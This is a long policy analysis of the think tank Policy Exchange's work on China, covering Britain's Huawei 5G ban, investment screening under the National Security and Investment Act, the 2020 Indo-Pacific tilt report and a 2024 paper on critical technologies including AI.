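# Policy Exchange on China: Huawei, the Indo-Pacific tilt and technology security

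## Huawei and Chinese investment: manage the risk or keep it out

Policy Exchange is a centre-right think tank in Westminster and a registered educational charity. It began in 2002 with Nick Boles as director and Michael Gove as chairman, both later Conservative ministers, and it has stayed close to the party since. Its *About* page lists two papers that Rishi Sunak wrote before he became prime minister. John Bew, who ran its foreign policy programme, became Boris Johnson's foreign affairs adviser in Downing Street in 2019.

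Companies, individuals and foundations fund Policy Exchange, which says it takes no commissions or government money and keeps full editorial control. It does not disclose its donors, according to DeSmog's critical profile, *Policy Exchange*. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a compliance case after a complaint of political bias, set out in Good Law Project's *Policy Exchange are breaching charity law*.

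The think tank's interest in China grew as British policy turned. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, courted Chinese investment and spoke of a "golden era". By 2019 the signals from Westminster conflicted. spiked's *Huawei and the UK's low-tech horizons* (2019) noted that Theresa May was still using Osborne's language three weeks before the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee described China as an "active challenger". In July 2020, after the new security laws in Hong Kong and the persecution of the Uighurs, a decision about mobile phone masts prompted Maddox, the Institute for Government's director, to pronounce the era over. *The Huawei U-turn will have wide repercussions* called the change of stance abrupt and profound.

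### What was at stake in 5G

5G is the fifth generation of mobile network technology. It carries more data than 4G, with shorter delays, and connects far more devices, so governments expected factories, vehicles and hospitals to depend on it. Only Nokia of Finland, Ericsson of Sweden and Huawei of China could supply Britain with the main equipment. The British government classed Huawei as a high-risk vendor, its term for a telecoms supplier whose equipment carries a special security risk.

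A mobile network has two main parts. The access network consists of the masts and antennae that connect phones. The core routes traffic and controls the system. A fault in one antenna usually affects a small area, whereas an attacker inside the core could watch or disrupt traffic on a much larger scale. If the two parts stay separate, a government can let a company it distrusts supply antennae while keeping it out of the core. If they merge, an intruder could enter at a mast and move towards the sensitive functions, so a rule about where the company's equipment can go would protect very little.

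5G made it harder to assume that a network's core and access functions are separate, because software now does jobs that once needed dedicated hardware, and because keeping delays short favours doing more of the computing near the user. James Sullivan and Rebecca Lucas acknowledged both difficulties in *5G Cyber Security*, a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank. They still concluded that the two kinds of function remain technically distinct and that operators can isolate a failure. In its *Statement on 5G suppliers* of July 2019, the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament had already called the terms "core" and "edge" misleading, because what matters is how sensitive a function is, wherever in the network it runs. The committee's formulation is better, and the government's later rules partly followed it.

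### Three decisions in fifteen months

In April 2019 the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers, decided in principle to let Huawei into the less sensitive parts of the network. The decision leaked, and May dismissed the defence secretary, Gavin Williamson, over the leak. The government had not made a final decision when May left office that summer.

Johnson's government confirmed the approach in January 2020, with limits. Huawei could supply no more than 35% of an operator's network. It could not supply the core, the "management plane" (the software layer that controls the whole network) or base stations near sensitive sites, as TheArticle's *The National Security Council is right not to ban Huawei* set out. Conservative backbenchers objected at once. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 4th March 2020* (2020) records that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, opened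 a debate on the security implications on 4 March. Six days later, 38 Conservatives voted for an amendment to exclude high-risk vendors altogether, cutting the government's majority to 24.

Then the government reversed itself. On 14 July Oliver Dowden, the culture secretary, told the Commons that operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and had to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. ITPro's *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn* reported his warning that the decision would delay 5G by up to two years.

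The removal is well advanced, though nobody outside government can say exactly how far. Operators had a lot to remove. A BT executive told the UK Parliament that Huawei equipment made up about two-thirds of the company's 4G radio network. Where a mast runs on older Huawei equipment, an operator has to replace it before adding another company's 5G antenna. A Vodafone executive quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan* said this had slowed the company's 5G rollout considerably, and expected to finish the replacement by mid-2027.

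ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024) reported that BT had missed the extended deadline of 31 December 2023 for removing Huawei equipment from its core network. By March 2026, BT's technology chief said the equipment was entirely gone from its 5G radio network and largely gone from 4G, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). Tarre's *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (2026) cited a connectivity specialist who blamed the replacement work for London's weak 5G.

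These are mostly the companies' own statements. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, said in an April reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it holds no list of breaches. It monitors the 35 providers that received legal directions and reports to the minister, who judges whether they have complied.

The cost is also uncertain. Before the ban, Vodafone told MPs that removal would cost it "single figure billions", according to ITPro's *Vodafone, BT*. BT later put its bill at £500 million, according to City AM's *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*. The European Union is now having the same argument on a larger scale. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a phase-out within 36 months, less than half the time Britain allowed, and Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reports that member states have since asked for flexibility. *EU push to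 remove Huawei, ZTE gear* (Huang, 2026) gives an industry estimate of up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure. Operators have an interest in high estimates, but Britain's experience of swapping whole sites suggests that the price of the 5G equipment alone is a poor guide to the total cost.

### The case for managing the risk

Engineers at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on cyber security, assumed the worst about every supplier, including Huawei, and asked what kind of network would survive. Russia had attacked British telecoms networks that contained no Russian equipment, so restricting equipment by country of origin could not be the main defence. A network that can survive any single failure protects against a hostile vendor, a criminal gang and a careless engineer.

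From there the NCSC concluded that admitting Huawei under strict limits could make the whole network safer than banning it, which the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament called counter-intuitive. The NCSC reasoned that, with three suppliers in the market, banning one would leave every operator dependent on the other two and remove competition that pushes those two to improve their security.

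Britain also had unusual knowledge of the company. Since 2010 a centre at Banbury, which Huawei paid for and GCHQ oversaw, had examined Huawei's hardware and code. Robert Hannigan, GCHQ's director until 2017, drew on that record when he wrote in the *Financial Times* in February 2019 that the NCSC had "never found evidence of malicious Chinese state cyber activity through Huawei" (quoted in the South China Morning Post).

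The same record also showed a weakness in this case. The Banbury centre's oversight board reported serious engineering flaws in 2018. *Towards a common 5G strategy*, a paper published by King's College London, recounts that a year later the board found "no material progress" on them and could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could contain the long-term risk. The board's finding meant that inspection had identified the problem without getting it fixed. Bad engineering is not sabotage, and other vendors have flaws too, but anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it, even if Huawei left it by accident.

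### The case for keeping Huawei out

Charles Parton, who spent much of his 37-year diplomatic career working on China, made the early case for excluding Huawei in a February 2019 RUSI report. He called letting the company in "at best naive, at worst irresponsible", as quoted in European Interest's *British security think tank reports on China*. His technical argument was that a backdoor, a concealed means of access, is much easier to hide than to find. If that is right, years of clean inspections are only weak evidence that the equipment is secure.

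Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, and two co-authors took this argument further in *Defending our Data*, a May 2019 paper for the Henry Jackson Society, a hawkish foreign policy think tank. They argued that British experts could not reliably find malicious features built into hardware, and cited cases in which governments had searched for two years and still missed some. They also argued that software updates could make 5G antennae vulnerable to signal blocking. This matters for the limits the government was planning, because vendors keep changing a product for years after an inspector approves one version. Richard Dearlove, a former head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, wrote in the foreword that Britain did not need to run the risk.

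The political argument against Huawei rests on Chinese law, so it does not depend on finding anything in the code. Article 7 of China's national intelligence law obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. Iain Duncan Smith said Huawei's assurance that it would refuse such a request was not credible. On this view, even if the company is honest now, its directors might one day have no choice. Prospect's *Keep Huawei out* (2019) added that a country that discovers a problem after building its network probably cannot rip it out and start again.

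Another worry was that China could gain influence without attacking the network, a risk that laboratory tests cannot measure. RUSI's *Committing to Huawei for 5G risks establishing a dependency* (2019), a short piece first printed in the *Financial Times*, predicted that ministers considering any policy Beijing disliked would have the phone network's vulnerability at the back of their minds.

Sullivan had a good reply to part of this. In RUSI's *Huawei, Not All the Way* (January 2020), he wrote that almost every vendor's equipment contains Chinese parts, so removing one brand does not remove China from the supply chain. Ericsson's customers also depend on hardware that nobody can fully inspect. The reply is weaker against the point about updates and maintenance, because a component maker usually has no further contact with the network, while the vendor that services it has a continuing reason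 to access it. Sullivan advised critics to argue openly from geopolitics instead of presenting political objections as technical ones.

### What the American sanctions settled

The official reason for the ban was the effect of new American restrictions, not either side's argument. In May 2020 the United States forbade companies that use American technology or manufacturing equipment from supplying Huawei. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such equipment, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was soon reported to be cutting Huawei off. Huawei would have to redesign its products around chips from other sources, and the British government concluded that it could no longer verify the security of those products.

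In RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, published on the day of the ban, Sullivan and Conrad Prince, a former senior GCHQ official, wrote that the new advice concerned Huawei's ability to function as a supplier. It contained no new finding about China's intentions and did not change the principles of risk management. They doubted that the ban would make the network materially more secure, and warned against relying too heavily on the remaining vendors.

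So those who wanted Huawei excluded got the decision they wanted without winning the technical argument. The timetable supports this reading, since a government that believed it had found an active Chinese threat inside its phone network would be unlikely to allow seven years to remove it. The Critic reported at the time that the Conservative rebels saw this tension and were unhappy about the long deadline.

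The episode did not vindicate the risk managers either. Their scheme depended on inspecting a known product from a supplier that would still be there in ten years, and the United States removed both conditions within weeks. Maddox thought ministers could have foreseen this because Washington had made its anger plain. The intelligence committee had warned a year earlier that the choice was geostrategic and should not be made on technical grounds alone. Those who wanted to exclude Huawei were right that depending on it would expose Britain to pressure from a great power, though the power that exploited this in 2020 was the United States.

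The stated reason may not fully explain the decision. The sanctions allowed ministers to change course without admitting a mistake, and they came when opinion on China had hardened in both main parties, a shift noted in the Centre for European Reform's *London calling Huawei out*. Prince and Sullivan conceded that the sanctions fit well with the new political climate. The sanctions probably explain why the official advice changed when it did, but it is harder to know how much they explain the political decision.

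The little evidence so far contradicts the fear that two suppliers would grow complacent. BT's technology chief said in 2026 that Ericsson and Nokia had improved significantly since replacing Huawei. But BT is only one customer, it now relies on these suppliers, and the comment concerns performance more than security.

### Where Policy Exchange stood

Policy Exchange had published a premise for excluding Huawei before the dispute began. *A Question of Power*, its 2018 paper on British strategy, called China's challenge "systemic" and urged the government to adopt the logic of long-term strategic competition. Anyone who accepts that has reason to object to buying critical equipment from a Chinese company, whatever engineers advise. Policy Exchange had also addressed the security of physical communications infrastructure in Sunak's 2017 paper on the vulnerability of undersea cables.

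Policy Exchange seems to have published little on Huawei itself. The milestones it lists for 2019 and 2020 include nothing on Huawei or 5G, and no Policy Exchange paper devoted to the subject has come to light from those years, although its longer foreign policy reports may touch on it. RUSI and the Henry Jackson Society published the papers that framed the argument. *A Very British Tilt*, the report of Policy Exchange's commission on the Indo-Pacific, appeared in November 2020, by which time the matter was closed.

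People around Policy Exchange publicly disagreed about the Huawei ban. Its chairman, the former Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer, called the ban "welcome" in the *Spectator* in July 2020. His *How to deal with an aggressive China* offered Australia as a model. Australia had criticised Beijing and suffered an 80% tariff on its barley, yet its total exports to China had still reached record levels. Downer argued that Britain should put values and the balance of power ahead of the possible loss of a few markets.

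Downer had once held a very different view of Huawei. He was a director of its Australian subsidiary (iTnews, *Downer, Brumby join Huawei Australia board*) when Australia barred the company from its national broadband network in 2012, and at the time he called the idea of its involvement in cyber warfare "completely absurd" (iTnews, *Downer blasts Huawei links to cyber attacks*). The *Spectator* article cites the 2012 ban as an early example of Australian firmness but does not mention the directorship. People may change their minds about China, and many did in those years, but readers would have wanted to know that he had been on the board.

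Hannigan, who later served as one of Policy Exchange's commissioners, took the opposite side. He wrote in the February 2019 article that calls for a blanket ban were "short on technical understanding", and that it was "nonsense" to claim that any Chinese technology anywhere in a 5G network posed an unacceptable risk. South China Morning Post's *Former British surveillance head says calls to freeze Chinese companies out* summarised the alternative: restrict where foreign equipment could go and keep several suppliers. The government adopted a similar policy eleven months later and abandoned it six months after that. On this evidence, Policy Exchange cannot claim the Huawei ban as its own achievement, and it does not appear to have done so.

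### Screening the buyers

Banning a supplier such as Huawei does not stop Chinese investors from buying British technology companies. An investor who acquires one gets its patents and engineers, and can move both abroad.

Imagination Technologies, a Hertfordshire firm that designs graphics processors, became the standard example. In September 2017 Canyon Bridge, a private equity fund backed by the Chinese state, agreed to buy it for £550 million. Days earlier President Trump had stopped the same fund from buying an American chipmaker, Lattice. British ministers did not intervene. In April 2020 the fund's state-owned backer, China Reform Holdings, tried to put four of its own directors on Imagination's board. It gave up after MPs and ministers objected, but the company was already foreign-owned and the government had relied on persuasion to stop the move.

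Parliament passed the National Security and Investment Act in 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. It requires buyers to notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence, communications, computing hardware, defence and energy. If they complete such a deal without approval, it is void. Outside those areas notification is voluntary, but ministers may "call in" a deal for review if they suspect a risk to national security, generally up to five years after completion. They can also call in purchases of assets such as land and intellectual property. Officials have 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in, and a full assessment can take a further 75. Ministers can then approve the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to sell.

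Ministers have used the full range of their powers. The first prohibition, in July 2022, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. That November, ministers ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell most of Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest semiconductor plant, more than a year after Nexperia had taken control of it.

Investors complain that the law is too broad and too secretive. It does not define national security, and it applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. In the year to March 2025 the government received more than 1,100 notifications but called in fewer than 60 deals for review. Published orders give only brief reasons, and the courts have been reluctant to overturn them. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, to an order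 that it sell a regional broadband company. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the evidence comes from intelligence, but it makes it hard for buyers to predict which deals ministers will allow.

The opposite complaint is that the Act is too weak, as Imagination again illustrates. The call-in power covers only deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, which excludes the 2017 purchase. It probably would not cover the attempt to appoint directors either, because the investor already controlled the company and was not acquiring anything. The Act applies to changes of control and is much less effective against an owner who moves knowledge out gradually. Its strictness towards China also depends on the ministers of the day, who want Chinese trade as well.

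The list of protected areas already covers much of what Policy Exchange regards as strategic. *From the Telegraph to the Cloud*, its 2024 report on technology and sovereignty by Halem and Solarz Hendriks, uses a list of six critical technologies, including quantum technology and semiconductors. Each has at least a partial counterpart among the 17 protected areas. In July 2025 ministers proposed changes in response to both complaints. The changes would add water companies to the list, give semiconductors and critical minerals their own categories, and exempt businesses from notifying certain internal reorganisations that leave ultimate control unchanged.

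## The case for an Indo-Pacific tilt, and the case against

Banning Huawei and screening Chinese buyers dealt with what China could do inside Britain, but left open how much effort Britain should make in China's own region. In November 2020, an international commission convened by Policy Exchange recommended in its interim report, *A Very British Tilt*, that Britain shift the weight of its foreign policy towards the Indo-Pacific, meaning the Indian and Pacific Oceans and the states around them, from India to Japan and Australia. This proposal became known as the tilt, as did the government's later policy of giving the region more diplomatic, trade and military effort.

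Stephen Harper, a former Canadian prime minister, chaired the 18 commissioners. Seven were British, among them Robert Hannigan and the former defence secretaries Michael Fallon and George Robertson. The others, none of them from China, included former foreign ministers of Australia and New Zealand, a former prime minister of Sri Lanka and the general secretary of Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation. Shinzō Abe, who had just stepped down as Japan's prime minister, wrote the foreword. He had done more than anyone to popularise the idea of a single Indo-Pacific region, through a speech to the Indian parliament in 2007.

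### From caution to commitment

Policy Exchange had started out much warier. In *UK Strategy in Asia*, Bew and Jones (2017) called it "absurd" to think that Britain could recover anything like its imperial presence in the region. They warned ministers against grandiose announcements and said that sending the new aircraft carrier would not alter the military balance. They thought Britain's best assets were its existing alliances and its seat on the UN Security Council. But they also argued that trade and security in Asia go together, so a government that wants a trade deal with Japan has to take an interest in Japan's security, and this will harm its relations with Beijing.

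Alessio Patalano, a specialist in East Asian warfare at King's College London, went further, calling in *Days of Future Past?* (2019) for an Indo-Pacific strategy with a forward military presence. A few months later, in *UK Defence from the ‘Far East’ to the ‘Indo-Pacific’* (2019), he wrote that this would require Britain to become a "resident" power, with a base and permanently stationed forces, ideally in Australia, and a multi-role amphibious ship. He argued that occasional visits would not be enough, because tensions had risen between 2013 and 2017 while British forces were absent.

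Jones and Patalano both helped with the commission's report, which falls between their positions. The commissioners wanted British forces in the region all year round, but through access agreements with partners, which they called "places, not bases". They therefore left out the Australian base that Patalano had proposed. They kept the 2017 warning about overreach but dropped most of the reluctance that came with it.

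### The argument for the tilt

The commissioners began with the region's economic weight. They wrote that it produces close to half of the world's output and holds more than half of its people, and that its sea lanes carry goods Britain and Europe depend on. Brexit had also given Britain a reason to look for markets outside the EU. But the report's own chart of regional GDP puts China at $14.1 trillion of about $30.3 trillion, so nearly half of the economic weight used to justify the tilt belonged to the country the commissioners wanted Britain to depend on less.

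The commissioners then asked for a strategy that "avoids a too narrow focus on China". They thought British policy had treated Asia as a Chinese market since the early 2010s and neglected Japan, India, South Korea, Australia and Southeast Asia. This is a fair criticism of the Osborne years. Even so, most of the problems they set out to solve came from China. They proposed a cleaner alternative to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure lending, and support for financial technology firms against Chinese-backed rivals. They also wanted sanctions on officials who had suppressed rights in Hong Kong, and regular ministerial contact with Taiwan.

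The commissioners wrote that the UK sought no new cold war but could not take a "value-neutral position between Beijing and Washington". Their paper mentions Huawei only here, as an example of how American worries about China were affecting the relationship with London. They were willing to work with undemocratic states such as Vietnam if those states valued their independence and were "geopolitically aligned". The order they wanted to defend therefore rested more on sovereignty than on democracy, which makes it easier to build a broad coalition but harder to keep claiming that its members share values.

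The practical programme combined a "prosperity agenda" for trade, technology, supply chains and the environment with a "security agenda" that included naval deployments, cyber defence and help for weak institutions. The commissioners paired the two because they thought neither would work alone: "there is no prosperity without security". They wanted more military exercises under the Five Power Defence Arrangements, a 1971 agreement with Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Singapore. They also wanted to secure the future of the joint UK-US base on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

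### The charter and the technology proposals

The most ambitious idea was an Indo-Pacific Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter that Roosevelt and Churchill issued in 1941. States in the region would take the lead in writing it, and Britain would support them. The commission suggested seven principles:

1. No country seeks territorial or other aggrandisement.
2. No territory changes hands by force, or without the freely expressed wishes of the people concerned.
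3. Every nation has free access to the high seas for peaceful purposes, including trade.
4. No nation uses technology to interfere in another's political, social or economic order.
5. No nation unlawfully takes digital intellectual property from another's government, businesses or citizens.
6. The internet, submarine cables and other telecommunications stay free and open.
7. Trade and aid agreements meet the highest standards of transparency and fair lending.

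The first three principles update the Atlantic Charter, and the last is plainly about Chinese loans. The fourth, fifth and sixth treat technology as a matter of regional order, like borders and sea lanes, but they do not fit together easily. The commissioners also proposed a Free and Open Internet Initiative, in which Britain would work with India, Australia or Japan to discourage laws that force search engines to block terms or internet providers to hand over user data. The initiative could include anti-censorship platforms, which Beijing would certainly call technological interference in its political order. The fourth principle forbids such interference, and the proposed charter has no procedure for settling the dispute.

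The other technology proposals were more concrete:

- **Strategic Resilience Initiative.** Britain would work with Australia, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia and South Korea to rely less on Chinese manufacturing. It would start with medical supplies such as protective equipment and ventilators, which were scarce in the pandemic.
- **Space Technology Alliance.** Brexit had shut Britain out of EU-funded space projects. A new body on the model of the European Space Agency would pool money with Canada, Australia, New Zealand, India, Japan and possibly South Korea for satellites, including navigation and surveillance systems.
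- **Cyber-Security Partnership.** British agencies and companies would share good practice and train the region's armed forces, with Australia, Japan and South Korea as the main partners.

The report contains surprisingly little on the technologies that now dominate discussion of competition with China. Artificial intelligence appears once, in a passage on "regulatory diplomacy", the effort to get other countries to adopt common technical rules. The commissioners cite the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, founded in June 2020, as a success to build on, and list its seven members from the region. They discuss AI as a matter of shared standards and do not mention an AI race. Nor do they mention 5G, semiconductors or investment screening. Their proposal for a regional investment treaty is in tension with screening, because it would protect investors from discrimination and give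 them a right to arbitration. They do not explain how the treaty would fit with a government's power to block a purchase on security grounds.

### What the trade chart implies

The report's chart of British trade with the region shows how hard it would be to diversify away from China. China accounts for £30.7 billion of about £105.7 billion, or 29%. Hong Kong adds £13.5 billion, bringing their combined share to about 42%. Japan is second to China at £15.2 billion. Trade with India, at £8.0 billion, would have to grow almost fourfold to match trade with China.

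To bring the combined share of China and Hong Kong down to a third without cutting that trade, Britain would have to increase its trade with the other economies in the chart by 43%, from about £61.6 billion to £88.3 billion. If trade with China grew in the meantime, the required increase would be larger.

These shares are only a rough guide. The chart is labelled "total trade", but its figures excluding China add up to £75.1 billion, while the report's text puts trade with the Asia-Pacific outside China at more than £113.2 billion. The chart may cover only exports, in which case it leaves out imports, which matter more to anyone worried about supply chains.

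### The objections

Britain had few ships to send. Robin Niblett, then director of the foreign affairs institute Chatham House, told a panel there in 2021 that the navy had 19 frigates and destroyers and expected to have about 20 by the end of the decade. The US Indo-Pacific Command has 375,000 personnel. RUSI's *The Military is the Fourth Instrument of UK Power in the Indo-Pacific* argued that a large British presence was neither justified nor useful, and pointed to the disproportionate cost of keeping forces so far away.

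The commissioners accepted much of this, writing that Britain's contribution would be limited outside major deployments. But they argued that small forces could still relieve the Americans, above all in the south of the region, from the eastern Indian Ocean to the Pacific islands, where the United States is stretched. They added that Britain could also offer specialised skills such as surveillance and anti-submarine warfare. This is a persuasive argument for patrols and training, but the commissioners gave no evidence for their claim that such forces would affect a potential enemy's calculations.

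NATO also needs Britain for anti-submarine warfare in the North Atlantic, so Britain has to decide which region comes first. Leslie Vinjamuri, another speaker on the panel, summarised the analyst Jeremy Shapiro's view that Britain should accept its status as a middle power and stick to NATO and the Euro-Atlantic, but she thought the criticism largely misplaced. John Bew, by then an adviser in Downing Street, told a Friends of Europe debate that British interests were "global as well as they are European". That is true, but it doesn't settle which interest should give way when money runs short, and the commission didn't settle it either. The commission suggested that bodies such as the Foreign Office could reserve 15% of their resources for the region and admitted that its plans needed "significant investment", but it gave no total cost or list of cuts. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine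 in 2022 made the omission look worse.

Other critics suspected that the tilt was driven by nostalgia for empire. In 1968 Harold Wilson's government, short of money, announced that British forces would leave their bases "east of Suez", and the phrase has come to stand for imperial retreat. In March 2021 the journalist Patrick Wintour reported warnings that Boris Johnson was indulging a "militarily dangerous imperial fantasy". Whitman (2021) made the more useful point in *UK sets its sights eastward* that the financial pressures behind the original withdrawal could return.

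Alexander Downer, a commissioner as well as Policy Exchange's chairman, answered that Britain would be an "enabler" and not a leader. He quoted warm words from Abe and from Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister. Neither was impartial, since Abe had written the foreword and Morrison praised the report while accepting a prize from Policy Exchange. Chatham House's *China and Brexit Drive the UK's ‘Tilt’ to Indo-Pacific* (2020) offered better evidence that Britain was welcome, citing a poll in which Southeast Asian policymakers overwhelmingly supported some formal relationship with it. RUSI also published a reply to the charge of nostalgia, arguing that British interest in Asia had grown with trade well before the Brexit referendum. The promise not to lead is harder to credit, because the table of 24 initiatives and organisations at the end of the report's summary gives Britain the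 role of "Lead" in ten of them.

The economic objection was that new trade agreements would bring little. Chatham House expected only modest initial benefits for business from the main one on offer, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which then linked 11 countries including Japan, Australia and Canada. It would not make up for the cost of leaving the EU. The commissioners did not dispute the estimates. "Trade is strategy, not just money", they replied, so an agreement could be worth signing for the relationships it built. This may well be right, but greater influence in Tokyo, for example, is much harder to measure than a rise in exports, and the commissioners proposed no way of measuring it.

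### What governments did next

The government made the tilt official policy in its Integrated Review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published in March 2021, four months after the report. Britain was to be "the European partner with the broadest, most integrated presence" in the region by 2030. Niblett said many people had expected something bolder, but he thought the modest version sensible. He noted that the review still put Euro-Atlantic security first, and that only two of its nine aims for the region were specifically about security. A commentary from King's College London pointed out that ministers had not defined the region they were tilting towards.

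The table lists the main recommendations alongside events before and after the report. ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, whose "dialogue partners" get regular access to its ministers. The Quad is an informal security grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia.

| Recommendation | Before November 2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Become an ASEAN dialogue partner | Britain had already applied | ASEAN agreed in August 2021 |
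| Join CPTPP | Ministers had declared their interest; Japan signalled support in 2018 | Britain applied in early 2021 and joined in December 2024 |
| Keep forces in the region all year | Ministers had announced a carrier deployment for 2021; warship visits resumed in 2018 | The carrier sailed in 2021, and two patrol ships followed to stay |
| Take part in the Quad | No formal bid | Britain has not joined |
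| Publish a separate Indo-Pacific strategy | Officials were discussing a "framework" | A short framework inside the Integrated Review |
| Support an Indo-Pacific Charter | No such plan | No charter |

The largest commitment was AUKUS, a pact that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop advanced military technologies together. It fits the report's general direction, since the commissioners wanted closer work with Washington and Canberra. But the commissioners discussed frigates, exercises and access to ports, and recommended nothing like a submarine programme that will last for decades.

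Labour, which took office in July 2024, has kept most of the commitments but given them lower priority. It appointed a minister for the Indo-Pacific, Catherine West, and brought Britain into CPTPP. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 adopted a "NATO first" policy, but that year a carrier group sailed to Japan and ministers signed a trade agreement with India. Bland, O'Sullivan and Bajpaee (2025), in *Why the Indo-Pacific should be a higher priority for the UK*, wrote that the Trump administration's early actions had forced Britain to concentrate on European defence, but argued that Asia still deserved more attention than it was getting. In January 2026 Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing to seek trade, which the commissioners might have seen as a step back towards the old emphasis on the Chinese market.

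### How much the report caused

Policy Exchange's *The Integrated Review* (2021) stated that the government had drawn "to a large extent" on the commission's report and that almost the entire official framework for the region mirrored it. Both the report and the framework include a persistent military presence, medical supply chains, cyber training and closer work with ASEAN. But they could be similar because both describe a policy that already existed.

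Much of the tilt already existed. Hemmings and Rogers (2020), in *Britain and the Quadrilateral*, dated it to "at least 2012", when Britain signed a defence agreement with Japan. One with Australia followed in 2013, and a regional defence staff opened in Singapore in 2016. In 2020 the Foreign Office set up an Indo-Pacific section and applied for a dialogue partnership with ASEAN, which the commissioners described as something Britain had "requested". On 24 November 2020, as the report came out, Emerald's *UK foreign policy is looking towards the Indo-Pacific* (2020) observed that the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, had already made clear that an "Indo-Pacific tilt" would be central to British strategy.

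The table supports the same conclusion. Where ministers did what the commission asked, they had usually started before it reported. They did not adopt its more distinctive ideas, such as the charter, the separate strategy and a role in the Quad. Space is a partial exception, because the Integrated Review promised more cooperation with Canada, Japan and Australia, which resembles the proposed alliance, though it did not create one. The report more plausibly helped ministers defend a decision they were already making, by giving them a detailed case backed by well-known foreign figures. Policy Exchange came close to saying this when it wrote that the report would "give confidence" to anyone arguing for the tilt.

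Policy Exchange has a better claim to influence through Bew. King's College London's *Professor John Bew* credits him with leading the Downing Street team that produced the 2021 review and its 2023 update, and with close involvement in AUKUS. He had left Policy Exchange for government in 2019, before the commission existed, so he took the earlier thinking with him, not the report. That thinking had already spread. At a Henry Jackson Society (2018) event, John Hemmings, presenting his own paper on Britain's role in Asia, said he had followed in Bew's footsteps. It is difficult to say how much of Bew's thinking belonged to Policy Exchange, since he was also a professor at King's throughout. He returned to the think tank as a senior fellow in 2025.

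## AI and other technologies as a contest between states

Policy Exchange's Indo-Pacific commission mentioned artificial intelligence once, as a subject for common rules. Four years later the think tank published *From the Telegraph to the Cloud* (2024), by Halem and Solarz Hendriks, two researchers in its National Security Unit. The paper treats AI and five other technologies as the means by which Britain and its allies will compete with China. It is the fullest statement of the think tank's view of technology found so far.

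BT Group supported the project, and part of the report covers telecoms investment. The authors wrote that BT had spent £12 billion on upgrades since 2020 and that such spending could not continue without stable revenues. They wanted ministers to reduce the tax burden on telecoms companies and to back Britain's "national champions" abroad, and they described BT as the only telecoms national champion in the Western world. Networks are expensive to build, and the authors may have held these views before BT got involved, but the recommendations suit BT so well that they need independent support. BT's sponsorship is less of a concern for the passages on AI and China.

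### From rivalry to a choice of routes

The argument starts from the return of rivalry between great powers. The authors expected the contest between the United States and China to shape every other country's choices, but doubted that two closed blocs would form as in the Cold War. They named six critical technologies that they thought would decide economic and military strength, and considered them together because progress in one often depends on another, as advanced AI depends on advanced chips.

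No middle power can pay for all six. Governments financed most of the decisive technologies of the Cold War, but private companies now pay for much of the work. Later figures support this view. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a Chatham House paper (Bego 2026), reports that the largest American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025.

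A country like Britain therefore has to decide whether to own a technology, develop it with others or secure access to what an ally has built. The authors illustrated the choice with nuclear weapons, and thought Britain had chosen better than France. France insisted on ownership, which brought it prestige, but they thought its force might not have hit its Soviet targets. Britain built its own hydrogen bomb but relied on American help after 1958, and its Trident missiles are American.

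The US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946 and restored it only after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Britain regained access partly because it had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help.

The authors did not say which route suits which technology, but their assessments and recommendations give some indication.

| Technology | Their view of Britain's position | What they recommended |
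|---|---|---|
| AI | Strong research, small data pool | Nothing specific to AI; it features in plans for an early warning system and AUKUS |
| Quantum technology | A coherent strategy, with £2.5 billion pledged over a decade | A quantum-secure communications network; export controls |
| Engineering biology (redesigning organisms for medical or industrial use) | Excellent laboratories, too little money to expand production | Domestic manufacturing, with the United States as main partner; export controls |
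| Advanced telecommunications | One dominant company and very high costs | Lower taxes, more suppliers, early deployment with Australia and Canada |
| Semiconductors | Good at design, unable to build a large industry | Nothing specific |
| Space | Specialist skills, but no complete national capability | Nothing specific |

The gap in the first row is surprising, since the authors called AI by far the most mature of the six.

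### Making a rival waste money

Cost imposition is a strategy of making a rival spend its limited resources inefficiently. The paper argued that China was already doing this to the West. If Beijing gets ahead in one technology, the United States and its allies may spend billions catching up without asking what they need that technology for.

A country can also limit the damage an enemy does to it, and Ukraine is the clearest example in the report. Ukraine had digitised much of its government in the 2010s, so it could copy most of its public data to cloud servers abroad, using portable, hardened devices from Amazon. The records therefore survive if a Russian missile destroys a government data centre.

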